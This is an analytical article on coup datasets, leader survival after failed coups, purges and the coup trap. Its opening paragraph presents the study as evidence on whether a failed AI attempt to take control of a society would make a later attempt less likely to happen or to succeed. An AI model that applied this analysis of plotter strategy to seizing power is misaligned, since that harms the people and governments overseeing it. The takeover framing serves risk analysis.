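# After a failed coup: cross-national evidence on survival, repeat attempts and later overthrow

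## What is a failed coup, and how do researchers count them?

A coup d'état is an illegal seizure of government from inside the state, usually by soldiers. An AI system that tried to take lasting control of a society, against its developers and governments, might fail the first time. People who worry about AI takeover want to know whether the next attempt would then be less likely to happen or to succeed. Nobody has a record of defeated AI takeovers, but political scientists have recorded nearly 500 coup attempts since 1950, about half of which failed.

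That record depends on the rules for which events to include, and those rules matter more for failed coups than for successful ones. A successful coup gets reported because it installs a new leader, but a failed one may last only a few hours in a country with few foreign reporters. The main source is then often a government that has its own reasons for describing events in a particular way.

### What counts as an attempt, and what counts as failure

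Researchers usually start with the definition that the political scientists Powell and Thyne (2011) drew up in *Global instances of coups from 1950 to 2010* after comparing 14 earlier lists. They define a coup attempt as an "illegal and overt" attempt by "the military or other elites within the state apparatus" to "unseat the sitting executive".

Each part of this definition excludes some events. Military pressure forced out the Argentine cabinet in 1959, but this does not qualify because President Frondizi kept his job. Tanzania's army drove Idi Amin out of Uganda in 1979, but this was not a coup because the army was foreign. The overthrow of Mosaddeq in Iran in 1953 does qualify because Iranians carried it out, even though it would probably not have happened without the CIA. A Thai general who publicly advised the prime minister to resign in 2008 broke no law, so that does not count either.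 The definition does not require any deaths.

Civilians inside the government can also plot coups. In 1962 Senegal's prime minister, Mamadou Dia, tried to take power but could not win over enough of the army. Powell and Thyne include such cases because civilians often start a coup and the army then decides how it ends. A list restricted to military plotters would tend to omit attempts that the army refused to join, and so would overrepresent successes.

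Under Powell and Thyne's rule, a coup attempt succeeds if the plotters seize power and hold it for at least seven days, and otherwise it fails. They concede that the one-week threshold is "somewhat arbitrary". Judging success by whether the plotters installed the government they wanted would require coders to know what the plotters wanted. That test might have counted the 2005 coup in Mauritania as a failure, even though it clearly removed its target, because the officers who took power later held elections and barred soldiers from standing.

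The 1991 coup in the Soviet Union is a hard case because the plotters did depose Mikhail Gorbachev, but he returned to power on the fourth day. Powell and Thyne record it as a failed coup because he was out of power for less than seven days, so Gorbachev enters the data as a survivor, meaning a leader still in power after a failed coup.

Powell and Thyne exclude plots that never became overt, partly because the press covers them unreliably and partly because rulers have an incentive to invent them as a pretext for repression. In October 2000, for example, the Haitian government arrested eight senior police officers and announced that it had foiled a coup. Nobody had moved against the president, and nobody can tell whether the officers would have. The exclusion seems right to me as a matter of data quality, but it also leaves out any real plots that were stopped early.

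"Failed coup" here means an attempt that got far enough for outsiders to see. The data therefore exclude plots that the secret police broke up the night before, although a ruler who stops conspirators that early has arguably beaten them more thoroughly than Gorbachev did.

A visible coup attempt can also be staged. The data appendix to *Terrorism and the Fate of Dictators* re-examines each Powell–Thyne failure in a dictatorship and has a separate flag for staged attempts. Coders apply it when the only evidence comes from the leader, and his opponents accuse him of orchestrating the attempt to get rid of rivals. The appendix also requires an overt act, which can be either the movement of troops or weapons or a public announcement by the plotters that the leader is out. In Benin in late 2025, for example, soldiers announced that they had ousted President Patrice Talon, while his entourage said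 that he was safe (Modern Ghana, *Africa coups*, 2025).

### The main datasets and where they disagree

Powell and Thyne began with 2,141 candidate events from the 14 earlier lists. After matching up the ones with full dates, they had 1,259 distinct alleged coups to check against newspapers and other records. They confirmed 450 as coup attempts. Of the rest, 171 had no evidence that anything had happened, 167 involved no open attempt to take power, and 153 were rebel fighting. Adding seven new cases gave them 457 attempts in 94 states between 1950 and 2010, of which 227 succeeded and 230 failed.

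To check for bias from relying on Western newspapers, they also tested whether the events they could not verify clustered in particular regions or decades. They found no statistically significant clustering. This is only partly reassuring because the test covers events that earlier scholars had already listed, so it cannot detect failed coups that no one recorded.

Two other global datasets matter for what follows. Chin, Carter and Wright (2021) introduced Colpus in *The Varieties of Coups D'état*. It adds information on who the plotters were, what they wanted and how they were related to the ruling group. The *Coup d'État Project*, run by the Cline Center at the University of Illinois, is much larger because it counts more kinds of event, including conspiracies and "auto-coups", in which a sitting leader seizes extra power. Powell and Thyne excluded 52 of these auto-coups.

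| Dataset | Period | Events | Share that failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Powell and Thyne, 2011 article | 1950–2010 | 457 attempts | 50.3% |
| Powell–Thyne file, later tally | 1950–2024 | 491 attempts | 50.1% |
| Colpus | from 1946 | share only | about half |
| Cline Center, version 2.2.2 | 1945–early 2026 | 880 attempts, plus 281 conspiracies | 46.4% of attempts |

The Cline Center's percentage comes from its 472 realized and 408 unrealized coups and excludes conspiracies. Counting conspiracies as failed attempts would raise the failure share from 46% to 59%.

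The Cline Center's counts also change. An earlier version, which ran to 2023, had 1,000 events: 443 realized coups, 352 failed attempts and 205 conspiracies. Two years of additions brought a net increase of 161 events, only 29 of them realized coups. Many of the new entries were old events, including 47 from Colpus and 66 that Powell and Thyne had discarded, according to the Cline Center's version history. The staff also reclassify individual events, such as one in Brazil in December 2022 that they moved from attempt to conspiracy. Researchers more or less agree on the successes, but they are still adding failures to their lists.

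The lists borrow from one another, so they do not confirm one another as much as their similar failure shares suggest. Powell and Thyne started from 14 earlier lists, and the Cline Center took entries from Powell and Thyne and from Colpus. The Center for Systemic Peace, which keeps its own list, added cases in 2011 after checking it against theirs.

The lists differ in the failed coups they record. In *The Rush To Personalize*, Timoneda, Escribà-Folch and Chin ran the same analysis of dictatorships on two of them, Colpus and Powell–Thyne, and found that their measures of failed coups correlate at 0.701, which means they share only about half of their variation. Part of the reason is that the lists define the leader differently. Powell and Thyne largely follow a roster of de facto national leaders, while Colpus follows a slightly different roster of regime leaders. Where a junta rules behind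 a civilian president, the two can differ on whether an attack on the president counts as an attack on the ruler.

The tables in that paper report results for both measures, so the effect of choosing one over the other is easy to see. The outcome is personalism, the degree to which a dictator alone controls appointments, the security forces and the ruling party, scored from 0 to 1. In the three years either side of a failed coup, personalism rises in all ten versions of the model, by 0.073 to 0.109 points with Colpus and by 0.065 to 0.136 with Powell and Thyne, and all of these estimates are statistically significant. The two sets of results agree less over the whole period from 1946 to 2010. With controls for other influences, the Colpus estimates fall to about 0.04 and none is significant, while the Powell–Thyne estimates are slightly larger and three of the four pass the lenient 10% test.

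So the choice of list can determine whether a weak, slow effect appears, but a strong, quick one shows up in any of them. Random coding errors also tend to shrink an estimated effect towards zero, so a null result from a noisy measure is poor evidence that there was no effect. The 0.70 figure comes only from dictatorships and may not hold for democracies.

### Current totals, and a puzzle about Africa

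On 29 August 2026 Powell and Thyne provisionally added that day's attempt in Niger to their dataset, with the outcome to follow, and warned that larger updates would soon bring "substantial revisions". The most recent full tally is 491 attempts and 245 successes, from *coups and regimes*, an analysis built on the dataset. *Leadership Transitions and Survival*, a dissertation that uses the same data, dates those 245 successes to 1950–2024. In July 2026 the Council on Foreign Relations, in *Coups and Other Irregular Leadership Changes* (2026), put the worldwide figure at more than 490.

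The current number must be a little higher. Soldiers took power in Madagascar and Guinea-Bissau in late 2025, and others tried to in Benin. If the file includes all three along with Niger, the total is at least 495.

*Why African Publics Turn to Military Coups* (Yekple and Mitkov, 2026) cites the Powell–Thyne data for "112 coup attempts and 111 successful coups" in Africa since 1950. If the attempts include the successes, this would mean that only one attempt had failed. That cannot be right, because the 2011 article already counted 169 African attempts by 2010, 51.5% of them successful.

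The 112 must be the failures. Added to the 111 successes, they make 223 attempts, about half of which failed, and this fits the other counts. TRT World's *1950 to 2023* (2023) gave at least 200 African attempts from the same data, around half of which lasted more than a week, and allAfrica's *Mali*, an August 2026 analysis, counts 222 successful and attempted coups between 1960 and 2024. The mistake is easy to make because the Powell–Thyne file codes failed coups as 1 and successful ones as 2, and a reader could take the 1s for all attempts.

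Counts of successful coups also differ, though by less. Yekple and Mitkov count eleven African coups between 2020 and 2025, while the recap in Modern Ghana has ten. The difference is probably Chad, which Yekple and Mitkov mention among the recent coup governments and the recap leaves out.

### Three outcomes

Once a coup has failed, researchers can start three different clocks, and much confusion comes from mixing them up.

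Survival after a failed coup can be measured by the leader's time in office or by the lifespan of the regime. The leader's time in office ends when the leader leaves, whether through a later coup, an election, a popular revolt or death. The regime is the set of rules and the group from which leaders are drawn, and it can outlast any one leader. The appendix to *Terrorism and the Fate of Dictators* lists 78 successful coups in dictatorships between 1970 and 2006, of which 40 replaced the leader but left the regime in place and 38 ended the regime too. Both the leader's rule and the regime can end soon after a failed coup. Gorbachev resigned in December 1991, four months after the plotters against him gave up, and the Soviet Union dissolved the same month.

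Classifying regime outcomes takes more guesswork when a coup fails, because coders have to judge what the plotters would have done. The same appendix has two Haitian cases in which the coders' reasoning is sensible but speculative. In April 1970 three Coast Guard cutters shelled the National Palace and then fled to Guantanamo. The coders treat this as an attempt to change the regime, because the commander, whose service the Duvalier family had sidelined, would probably have ruled without them. In April 1989 junior officers kidnapped General Prosper Avril and drove him to the airport, where his guards rescued him. The coders class this as an attempt to reshuffle the leadership.

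The remaining measure is the time until the next coup attempt, which can depend on whether a researcher follows the leader or the country. A leader who survives a coup and dies of natural causes two years later can face no more attempts, but his country can. The evidence for a coup trap, in which countries with past coups have more of them later, is about countries rather than leaders.

### Removal risk

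Average time in office is a poor measure for these comparisons. Some leaders are still in power when the data end, so their total tenure is unknown. Leaving them out would understate how long survivors stay in office.

Researchers therefore work with the removal risk, which statisticians call the hazard: the chance that a leader still in office loses it in the next year. Every year in which a leader could have fallen counts as evidence, including the years of leaders who have not fallen yet. If the removal risk in year *t* is *h(t)*, the chance of lasting five years is

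(1 − *h(1)*) × (1 − *h(2)*) × … × (1 − *h(5)*).

Small differences in annual risk add up over time. A leader with a constant 10% annual risk of losing office has a 59% chance of lasting five years, while one with a 7% risk has a 70% chance. The risk may also change over time. It might drop sharply in the year after a failed coup and then climb back, and a single average would hide this.

Removal risk covers every way of losing office. The chance of a successful coup is the part that shows whether a state has become harder to seize. It equals the attempt rate (how often people try) multiplied by the success rate (the share of attempts that succeed). *Coups and regimes* compares the 491 attempts with more than 12,000 country-years, which gives roughly 4 attempts per 100 country-years. Half succeed, so a typical country has faced about a 2% chance of losing its government to a coup in any given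 year.

The two rates can be very different in countries that look equally troubled. Haiti and Venezuela each have 13 attempts in that tally, of which nine succeeded in Haiti and none in Venezuela.

The number of attempts and their success rate can also move in opposite directions over time. Powell and Thyne found that attempts had become much rarer since the mid-1960s, but that the success rate rose from 2003 to 2010, when 12 of 18 attempts succeeded. A fair coin would land heads at least 12 times in 18 tosses about one time in eight, so the rise may have been due to chance, which is a much less plausible explanation for the fall in attempts.

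A failed coup could plausibly have the same mixed effect. Suppose it frightens off the careless plotters, so that the yearly chance of an attempt falls from 4% to 2%, but those who still try are better prepared and succeed 75% of the time instead of 50%. The yearly risk of a successful coup would then fall only from 2% to 1.5%, even though attempts had halved. Because plotters choose when to act, the success rate reflects only the attempts people thought worth making, and it doesn't give the odds that any particular plot would have had.

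When a dataset misses failed coups, it understates the attempt rate and overstates the success rate. These errors cancel when the two rates are multiplied, because the result is the number of successful coups per country-year, which doesn't depend on the number of failures. Estimates of how often governments fall to coups are therefore more reliable than estimates of how often people attempt them.

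## Do leaders who defeat a coup attempt stay in power longer?

Dictators who defeat a coup and then purge their rivals harshly tend to rule longer than those who purge lightly. The evidence is much weaker on whether leaders who defeat a coup attempt last longer than leaders who never face one. A simple comparison of how long each group lasted will favour the leaders who defeated a coup, even if the coup did not help them stay in power.

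### Why a failed coup might help a ruler

The Wagner Group, a Russian mercenary force, mutinied and then gave up on 23 and 24 June 2023. War on the Rocks' *When Failed Coups Strengthen Leaders* argued that Vladimir Putin might become harder to oust than ever, though some Western commentators saw the mutiny as the beginning of the end for him. Its reasons come from Timoneda and colleagues. Plotters have to come into the open, so a failed coup shows the ruler who his enemies are and which officers and ministers stood by him. It also gives wavering insiders a reason to display their loyalty, and anyone planning another attempt may be deterred by having just seen one fail.

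Powell, Smith and Chacha (2019), in *Failed coups, democratization, and authoritarian entrenchment*, add that a failed attempt gives the ruler a pretext to dismiss people from the army and the government who would have been hard to dismiss before, including some who had nothing to do with the plot.

According to Powell and his co-authors, Thyne and Powell argued in 2016 that a failed coup is instead a credible sign that a ruler may soon lose power. A dictator who recognizes this might hold elections and risk losing them rather than wait for another coup attempt. On this view, the failed coup exposes a weakness that was already there.

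War on the Rocks discusses four historical cases that people cite for the view that failed coups strengthen leaders, but only Recep Tayyip Erdogan's fits. Julius Caesar and the Austrian dictator Engelbert Dollfuss were both killed, although one-man rule outlasted them. Saddam Hussein stayed in power for a dozen years after the 1991 revolt, in which he at one point lost control of 14 of Iraq's 18 provinces, but that was a popular uprising, not a coup. Part of the Turkish military tried to overthrow Erdogan in July 2016, and 251 people died. Over the next nine months the authorities detained more than 113,000 people and arrested more than 47,000 of them. Erdogan won another election seven years after the coup attempt.

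Another example is Paul Biya of Cameroon, who put down a revolt by his own Republican Guard in April 1984 and governed for decades afterward. But people remember Erdogan and Biya as rulers who defeated coups partly because they stayed in power. Mikhail Gorbachev also defeated a coup attempt but lost office four months later.

### Harsh purges and long tenures

Easton and Siverson (2018), in *Leader survival and purges after a failed coup d’état*, asked why some leaders who survive a coup attempt stay in power much longer than others. They hypothesized that survivors use the failed coup to purge known and potential rivals, which should protect them by removing people who might try again and frightening those who remain. If so, leaders who carry out more severe purges should stay in office longer.

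One study built a dataset measuring how much punishment followed each failed coup, then estimated how purging affected how long the leader stayed in power. More severe purges were associated with longer tenures among authoritarian leaders, but democratic leaders gained no advantage from purging. Changes in military spending did not lengthen tenure for either group.

The null result for democratic leaders is not very surprising, because voters and term limits remove most of them, and purging the officer corps affects neither. Failed coups can still affect democracies in other ways. Powell and colleagues found that they tend to reinforce whatever path a country was already on, and that elected reformers also use them to get rid of opponents. A reformer can benefit from this without staying in office any longer.

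The result on military spending matters because paying officers is the obvious alternative to punishing them. If money bought loyalty, leaders who survived a coup attempt and then raised the army's budget should have lasted longer. But rulers may raise military budgets mainly when they are frightened. Higher spending could then help a little without appearing to, because the leaders who spent more were in greater danger to start with.

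Every leader in this comparison had already defeated a coup, so it cannot show whether defeating one lengthens a leader's tenure. If, for example, survivors who purge harshly lose office at a rate of 7% a year and those who purge lightly at 12%, the harsh group will last another 14.3 years on average and the lenient group another 8.3. A study of survivors alone would correctly report that harsh purges go with longer tenure, but whether the coup helped depends on how long similar leaders last when nobody attacks them. If those leaders lose office at 6% a year, they last 16.7 years on average, and even the harsh group would have lasted longer without the coup. If they lose office at 10% a year, they last ten years, and a coup followed by a harsh purge appears to lengthen tenure.

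Timing can also distort the comparison among survivors, because purges take time. The number of people detained in Turkey rose from 113,000 after nine months to 160,000 later on. A leader who fell six weeks after defeating a coup would not have had time to detain that many people, however vindictive he was. If researchers count all the punishment a leader ever imposed, leaders who lasted longer will tend to look harsher simply because they had more time to punish people. Researchers can avoid this by counting only the punishment in a fixed period, such as the first six months, and measuring survival from the end of that period.

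### Why survivors look long-lived anyway

Comparing leaders who survived a coup attempt with all other leaders creates a similar but larger problem. Suppose every leader has a 10% chance of losing office each year, and a coup attempt doesn't change that. The average leader then lasts ten years, including the year he loses office.

In this example, leaders who face a coup attempt in their fifth year and are still in office at the end of it have already served five years. They have the same 10% annual risk of losing office as other leaders, so on average they serve another ten. Their average total is fifteen years, compared with ten for all leaders, even though the attempt did not affect their risk.

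The extra five years come from the way the group was chosen. A leader can face a coup attempt in his fifth year only if he is still in power then, so the group leaves out every leader who fell in the first four. Epidemiologists call this immortal time bias, and it arises when they compare patients who lived long enough to receive a treatment with patients who did not.

The gap is larger if coups can happen at any time. At the rates in the Powell–Thyne data, a leader has roughly a 2% chance of defeating a coup in a typical year. If the overall risk of removal stays at 10%, including removal by successful coups, then each year 10% of leaders lose office, 2% defeat a coup and 88% experience neither.

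Each year, 12% of leaders are either removed or survive a failed coup, so the average wait for the first of these events is 1 ÷ 0.12, or 8.3 years. Five in six leaders are removed at that point, after an average of 8.3 years in power. The other one in six survive a failed coup and stay another ten years on average, for a total of 18.3 years.

| Group, when a failed coup has no effect on removal risk | Average total years in office |
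|---|---|
| All leaders | 10 |
| Leaders who defeat a coup in year five | 15 |
| All leaders still in office at the end of year five | 15 |
| Leaders who defeat at least one coup, at any time | 18.3 |
| Leaders who never defeat one | 8.3 |

Leaders who defeat a coup attempt do not stay in power longer than other leaders who had served equally long when the comparison began, as the second and third rows show. Averaging the two groups in the last two rows would wrongly suggest that defeating a coup more than doubles a leader's time in office, because those averages don't account for time already served.

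In the example, a survivor's remaining time in office after the coup attempt can be compared with a new leader's whole time in office, since both come to ten years. This works only because the risk of removal stays constant in the example, whereas it probably changes over time for real dictators.

### Removal risk and years in office

*Power sharing and leadership dynamics in authoritarian regimes* (Svolik 2009) offers an explanation of why some dictators last much longer than others. A dictator shares power with a ruling coalition but can use his position to take more of it at the coalition's expense. The coalition's main defence is to threaten a coup. Svolik shows that the result can be a contested dictatorship, where this threat still restrains the ruler, or an established one, where he has gathered so much power that his allies can no longer credibly threaten him.

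In his later book, *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule*, Svolik cites Saddam Hussein as a dictator who built a personal autocracy and stayed in power for decades, and contrasts his rule with contemporary China, where leadership changes had become regular. According to its publisher, the book's statistical analysis covers leaders and ruling coalitions in dictatorships from 1946 to 2008.

If Svolik is right, the average risk of removal by insiders should fall the longer a dictator has been in office. This could happen because rulers become safer as they accumulate power, as Svolik describes. But the average can also fall when no ruler becomes any safer, because the vulnerable ones are removed sooner.

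Suppose half of all new dictators are strong and face a constant 5% risk of removal each year, while the other half are weak and face a constant 15% risk. The average risk in the first year is 10%. After five years, 77% of the strong rulers remain but only 44% of the weak ones, so the average risk among those left is 8.6%. It falls to 7.5% after ten years and 6.0% after twenty, even though no individual ruler's risk has changed.

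In this example, a new dictator can expect 13.3 years in office, while one who has already served five years can expect another 15.1. Comparing a dictator who survives a coup attempt in year five with newcomers would therefore be misleading, because the attempt would seem to add almost two years in office even if it had no effect.

Comparing leaders with equal years in office removes that error but leaves another, because strong rulers are more likely than weak ones to defeat a coup. Suppose strong rulers defeat 75% of the coups they face and weak rulers 25%, and that plotters attack both kinds equally often at the end of year five. Strong rulers make up 64% of those still in office at that point, but 84% of those who defeat a coup. The survivors' removal risk is 6.6% a year, against 8.6% for all leaders with the same time in office. A researcher who matched leaders on years in office would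 find that survivors were safer, and could easily attribute this to the failed coup.

The bias can also run the other way, since plotters presumably prefer weak targets. If they attack weak rulers three times as often as strong ones, the two effects in this example cancel, and survivors look like everyone else. If the preference is stronger, survivors look worse. The overall failure rate does little to show how strong the preference is. It would be 57% if plotters ignored strength and 43% if they attacked weak rulers three times as often, and the real figure of about half lies between the two.

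### What better comparisons have found

Comparing the same leader before and after a coup attempt controls for permanent differences between leaders, such as political skill or home region, but the method cannot work for removal risk. A leader who survived an attempt had not lost office in any earlier year, so his removal rate before the attempt is always zero. His risk can therefore only appear to stay level or rise afterwards.

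Researchers who compare the periods before and after a failed coup therefore have to study an outcome that can rise or fall. Timoneda and colleagues studied personalism, which rises in the years around a failed coup. They describe the attempt as revealing information and giving the dictator a motive and an opportunity to take power from his allies quickly.

*The Morning After*, a 2022 article in the *Journal of Politics*, studies cabinets after failed coups, using records of more than 23,000 ministers in 115 autocracies between 1967 and 2016. Its statistical model controls for lasting differences between countries, such as some being less stable than others. A replication report by Oswald, Walterskirchen and colleagues summarises the article as finding that failed coups lead to more cabinet purges. Ministers in defence and diplomacy and the highest-ranking ministers are more likely to lose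 their jobs, while those who have served longer or are politically aligned with the ruler tend to keep theirs.

These are fairly good reasons to think that a failed coup changes how a dictator rules, but neither study measured whether the changes keep him in office longer.

Comparing before and after has another weakness, because coups do not happen at random times. In Kenneth Kaunda's Zambia, for example, protests spread across the country after international lenders demanded austerity and the government cut food subsidies. By 29 June 1990, according to Powell and colleagues, the authorities had arrested over 500 protesters and the security forces had killed nearly 30. The next morning a group of soldiers broadcast that they had taken power, and crowds came out to celebrate. The coup failed, and Kaunda lost a multiparty election the following year.

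Kaunda might well have lost the election even if the soldiers had not acted, because the economic crisis that led them to act had also turned the public against him. In a dataset, though, he looks like a leader weakened by a failed coup. Powell and colleagues think the same problem affects earlier work on failed coups. Many coup attempts aim to block a change the government has already begun, but the datasets record the change when it is complete, often years later. In cases like Kaunda's, this error makes failed coups look more damaging to rulers than they are.

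The remaining option is to compare leaders with equal years in office and adjust for differences in strength as well as the data allow. *Reshuffles or Dismissals?* (Baturo and Olar 2026) comes close to this. It analyses the survival of dictators between 1967 and 2020 and accounts for failed coups, other threats, political institutions and several measures of the leader's strength. But it studies how a dictator's treatment of his ministers affects his survival, and includes failed coups only as a control. None of the studies discussed here set out to estimate whether a ruler who has just defeated a coup is safer than an equally strong ruler, with the same years in office, who never faced one.

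### Strong rulers and harsh purges

The comparison of strong and weak rulers also matters for Easton and Siverson's main finding, because dictators choose how harshly to purge. If rulers who were already secure purge more harshly, harsh purges will be associated with longer tenures even if purging does not help rulers stay in power.

Dismissing powerful officers can provoke a coup. In 1999 Pakistan's prime minister, Nawaz Sharif, dismissed his army chief, Pervez Musharraf, while Musharraf was abroad. Musharraf's supporters refused to obey the replacement, and within 17 hours they had seized the main state buildings and arrested Sharif. Sudduth (2016), in *Strategic Logic of Elite Purges in Dictatorships*, uses this and similar cases to ask why a ruler who fears a coup would risk provoking one.

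She answers with a two-period game. A dictator chooses how hard to purge, *c*, where zero means no purge and any purge lowers his payoff by *k*. The officers see his choice and can either attempt a coup immediately, with probability *p₁* of success, or wait. If they wait, the purge takes effect, and their chance of success in the second period falls from *p₂* to *p₂*/(1 + *c*). The winner of a coup gets a prize worth *π*, which is less than 1 because fighting wastes some of what is at stake.

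In the second period the dictator buys the officers off with the smallest share they will accept, which is what a coup would be worth to them: *πp₂*/(1 + *c*). Looking ahead to this, the officers strike immediately if *p₁* is greater than *p₂*/(1 + *c*). The harshest purge that a dictator can get away with is therefore

*c\** = *p₂*/*p₁* − 1.

He carries it out if the cost *k* is at most *π*(*p₂* − *p₁*), the amount he saves on buying off the officers.

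Suppose the prize is 0.8 and the officers will have a 50% chance of success in the second period. If they are badly disorganised now and have only a 20% chance, the dictator can safely choose a purge of *c* = 1.5, which lowers their future chance to 20% and their share from 0.40 to 0.16. If their present chance is 40%, the harshest safe purge is *c* = 0.25, which lowers their future chance to 40%. If their present chance is 50% or more, any purge would provoke a coup, so he leaves them alone.

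In this model, rulers purge more harshly when the officers are already weak, so comparing harsh purgers with lenient ones also means comparing rulers who faced weak opponents with rulers who faced strong ones. The purge still has an effect, because without it the officers in the first case would have recovered to a 50% chance instead of staying at 20%. Easton and Siverson's result is therefore probably due partly to the purge and partly to the circumstances that made it possible, but how much each contributed is unknown.

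Sudduth tested the argument using data on purges of military and security officers by 438 leaders in 111 authoritarian countries from 1969 to 2003. She focused on leaders who had just taken power in a coup, since few people are willing and able to launch another soon afterward. As the model predicts, dictators purged more when the elite's ability to remove them was temporarily low.

Her doctoral dissertation, *Domestic Political Institutions, Leadership Survival and Conflicts in Dictatorships* (published under the name Koga), makes the same argument about failed coups, which it says also temporarily reduce the elite's ability to coordinate. This is the best reason I know of to think that a failed coup helps a dictator, because the coup itself gives him a chance to purge safely. It also implies that the benefit depends on his acting before the elite recovers.

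Sudduth (2017), in *Coup risk, coup-proofing and leader survival*, combined several indicators of the military's willingness and ability to organise a coup into one estimate of coup risk. She found that rulers do less coup-proofing as this risk rises, the opposite of what most scholars had assumed. Rulers in the most danger are the least able to risk offending their officers. Rulers who coup-proof would therefore stay in power longer than those who don't, even if coup-proofing had no effect.

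The problem is probably worst for the most violent purges. Sudduth points out in her earlier article that a ruler must already have complete control of the secret police or a similar force to carry one out. She treats a dictator who can organise a large-scale purge as one who has already consolidated power. These purges are presumably at the top of any scale of punishment, so they would contribute heavily to a link between severity and tenure.

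A similar doubt applies to evidence that leniency is dangerous. *Tenure through Tyranny?* follows leaders month by month in 69 African and Latin American states between 1990 and 2006. Leaders were vulnerable to coups when they seemed to repress dissidents less than people would normally expect for that kind of challenge. This could be because a visibly soft response invites an attack, or because some rulers respond softly after losing control of the police or the army, and insiders can see this.

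Baturo and Olar's findings seem to contradict Easton and Siverson's. Using records of autocratic cabinets, they separate dismissals, which remove people from the ruling group, from reshuffles, which move them to other posts of similar rank. In the median case, each affects about one top official in seven every year. Dismissals raise a dictator's risk of removal, while reshuffles lower it. They argue that dismissals make the remaining officials doubt that they have a future under the ruler, whereas reshuffled officials expect to keep a place but never stay anywhere long enough to build a power base. Alexander Lukashenko of Belarus, for example, had eight chiefs of the security police between 1994 and 2020, of whom seven moved to other important jobs and one retired.

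Baturo and Olar, who find dismissals harmful, acknowledge that observational data cannot settle whether the relationship is causal. But if secure rulers dismiss more people, as Sudduth's work on officers suggests, dismissals would look more helpful than they are. This bias therefore cannot explain Baturo and Olar's result, and may have hidden part of the harm.

The two findings can both be true. Easton and Siverson studied punishment after a failed coup, when the ruler knows who some of his enemies are and the others are in disarray. Baturo and Olar studied dismissal as a general policy, and they accept that some dictators benefit from purging people who threatened them. A dictator might gain from one harsh purge in the months after a failed coup but lose by continuing to dismiss ministers every year, when those he removes are less likely to be plotters and those who stay have more reason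 to plot.

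## Does a failed attempt make another attempt more likely?

Countries that have recently had a coup attempt are much more likely than others to have another, a pattern that political scientists call the coup trap. This is partly because some countries are prone to coups for lasting reasons, and would keep having attempts even if earlier ones had no effect. The broadest test so far suggests that attempts also cluster in time within countries, which lasting differences between countries cannot explain. But that test pools failed and successful attempts, and none of the studies discussed here estimates the effect of a failed attempt separately.

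### The original finding

The standard reference is Londregan and Poole's *Poverty, the Coup Trap, and the Seizure of Executive Power* (1990), which covers 121 countries from 1950 to 1982. They wanted to know how far poverty causes coups, which a simple comparison can't show because coups might also cause poverty.

Londregan and Poole modelled coups and income together, so that each could affect the other. Low income significantly raised the chance that a coup would overthrow the government. Even after they allowed for the effect of income, countries that had had a coup were more likely to have further ones. They found little evidence that coups affected income growth.

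Coups seem to have little effect on income, so the trap is unlikely to work through the economy, with each coup making a country poorer and poverty making another coup more likely. The after-effect probably comes from politics or from the army.

Londregan and Poole studied governments that coups actually overthrew. What happens after a government survives could be quite different.

### Why a failure might have different effects

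Several explanations of the coup trap apply only to successful coups. Collier and Hoeffler (2005), in *Coup Traps*, argue that loyalty normally restrains an army, and that officers who take power by force destroy the basis for that loyalty. Such officers can't easily claim that their own coup was legitimate but the next one would not be. Belkin and Schofer (2003), in *Toward a Structural Understanding of Coup Risk*, add that coups tend to weaken the courts and legislatures that might resist another. They also cite the political scientist Samuel Finer, who observed that other units soon threaten victorious officers, which is why counter-coups are so common.

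None of this follows directly from a failed coup, because the old government is still in power with whatever legitimacy it had, and at least some of the plotters are usually dead, abroad or in prison.

Other explanations could apply to both successful and failed coups. Gassebner, Gutmann and Voigt (2016) point out in *When to Expect a Coup D'État?* that plotters have to find out who would join them without alerting the government, and that a recent coup shows that somebody managed it. A failed coup shows this too, but it also shows that too few people joined or that the rest of the army fought back.

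They set out the plotters' choice as a simple sum. Plotters act if

*p* × *B* + (1 − *p*) × *C*

is better than leaving things as they are, where *p* is the chance of success, *B* is the payoff from winning and *C* is the (negative) payoff from losing. Suppose that leaving things alone is worth 0, winning is worth 10 and losing costs 10. Plotters then need a better than 50% chance of success. If the ruler executes the next group that fails, so that losing costs 30, they need 75%. If he lets them off lightly and losing costs only 2, they need 17%. So a failed coup could deter or encourage the next plotters, depending on how the ruler treats the losers and on what everyone learns about the odds.

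The people who defeat a coup can later stage one themselves. In March 2021 Niger's presidential guard, under General Abdourahamane Tchiani, fought off soldiers who attacked the palace two days before a new president took office. In July 2023 the same guard detained that president and Tchiani took over. Sudan's army put down an attempted coup in September 2021, and its commander, Abdel Fattah al-Burhan, seized power five weeks later. Two cases don't show that this is common, but defeating a coup shows a commander that he controls the troops who can decide whether one succeeds.

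### What the studies count

The main studies define the earlier event differently, which affects how much each of them can tell us about failures.

| Study | Coverage | Earlier events that count | Later event predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Londregan and Poole | 121 countries, 1950–1982 | Successful coups | Successful coup |
| Belkin and Schofer | 167 countries, 1960–2000 | Successful coups in the past ten years | Any attempt |
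| Collier and Hoeffler | Africa, 1960–2001 | Plots, failed attempts and successful coups | Each of the three |
| Gassebner and colleagues | 164 countries, 1952–2011 | All attempts | Any attempt |

Belkin and Schofer rebuilt Londregan and Poole's model with newer data. Each coup in the previous ten years raised the odds of an attempt in a given year by about 78%, which would raise a 5% risk to about 8.6%. When they added controls for domestic unrest, military government, regional conflict and recent war, the increase in the odds fell to about 28%, which would raise a 5% risk to about 6.3%.

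The smaller figure may be too low. Successful coups often produce military governments, so military rule may be one way that one coup leads to another. Holding military rule constant removes that part of the effect.

In Belkin and Schofer's last model, past coups are no longer statistically significant. This is weak evidence against the coup trap, because the model also includes their own index of coup risk, which adds together scores for the strength of civil society, the legitimacy of the regime and whether a successful coup had occurred in the past ten years. The index already contained much of the information about past coups, so a separate count had little left to explain.

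Collier and Hoeffler come closest to testing the effect of failed attempts. They used records of 145 plots that went no further, 109 failed attempts and 82 successful coups, and measured the time since the last event of any kind. This was the only one of their five main variables that stayed significant when they switched to annual data. If successes alone raised the risk of further trouble, it should have predicted poorly, because only about a quarter of the events were successes.

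Collier and Hoeffler acknowledge that governments may have invented some of the plots, and a government that kept doing so would add a run of false plots to the data. They found the same pattern when they predicted only overt attempts, which is reassuring, but they still counted the time from the last event of any kind, including plots.

### How fast the added risk fades

Collier and Hoeffler split each year into five periods of 73 days because events sometimes came close together. Burkina Faso, for example, had three plots, a failed attempt and a successful coup in 1983. In a country with average characteristics, the chance of a new event was 2.17% per period, or 10.4% over a year. Doubling the time since the last event cut this risk by 62.7%.

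The average time since the last event in their data was 8.7 years, which corresponds to a yearly risk of 10.4%. After twice as long, about 17 years, the risk would be about 4%. Under their model, these figures imply a yearly risk of roughly 23% immediately after an event, 15% after five quiet years, 9% after ten and 3% after twenty.

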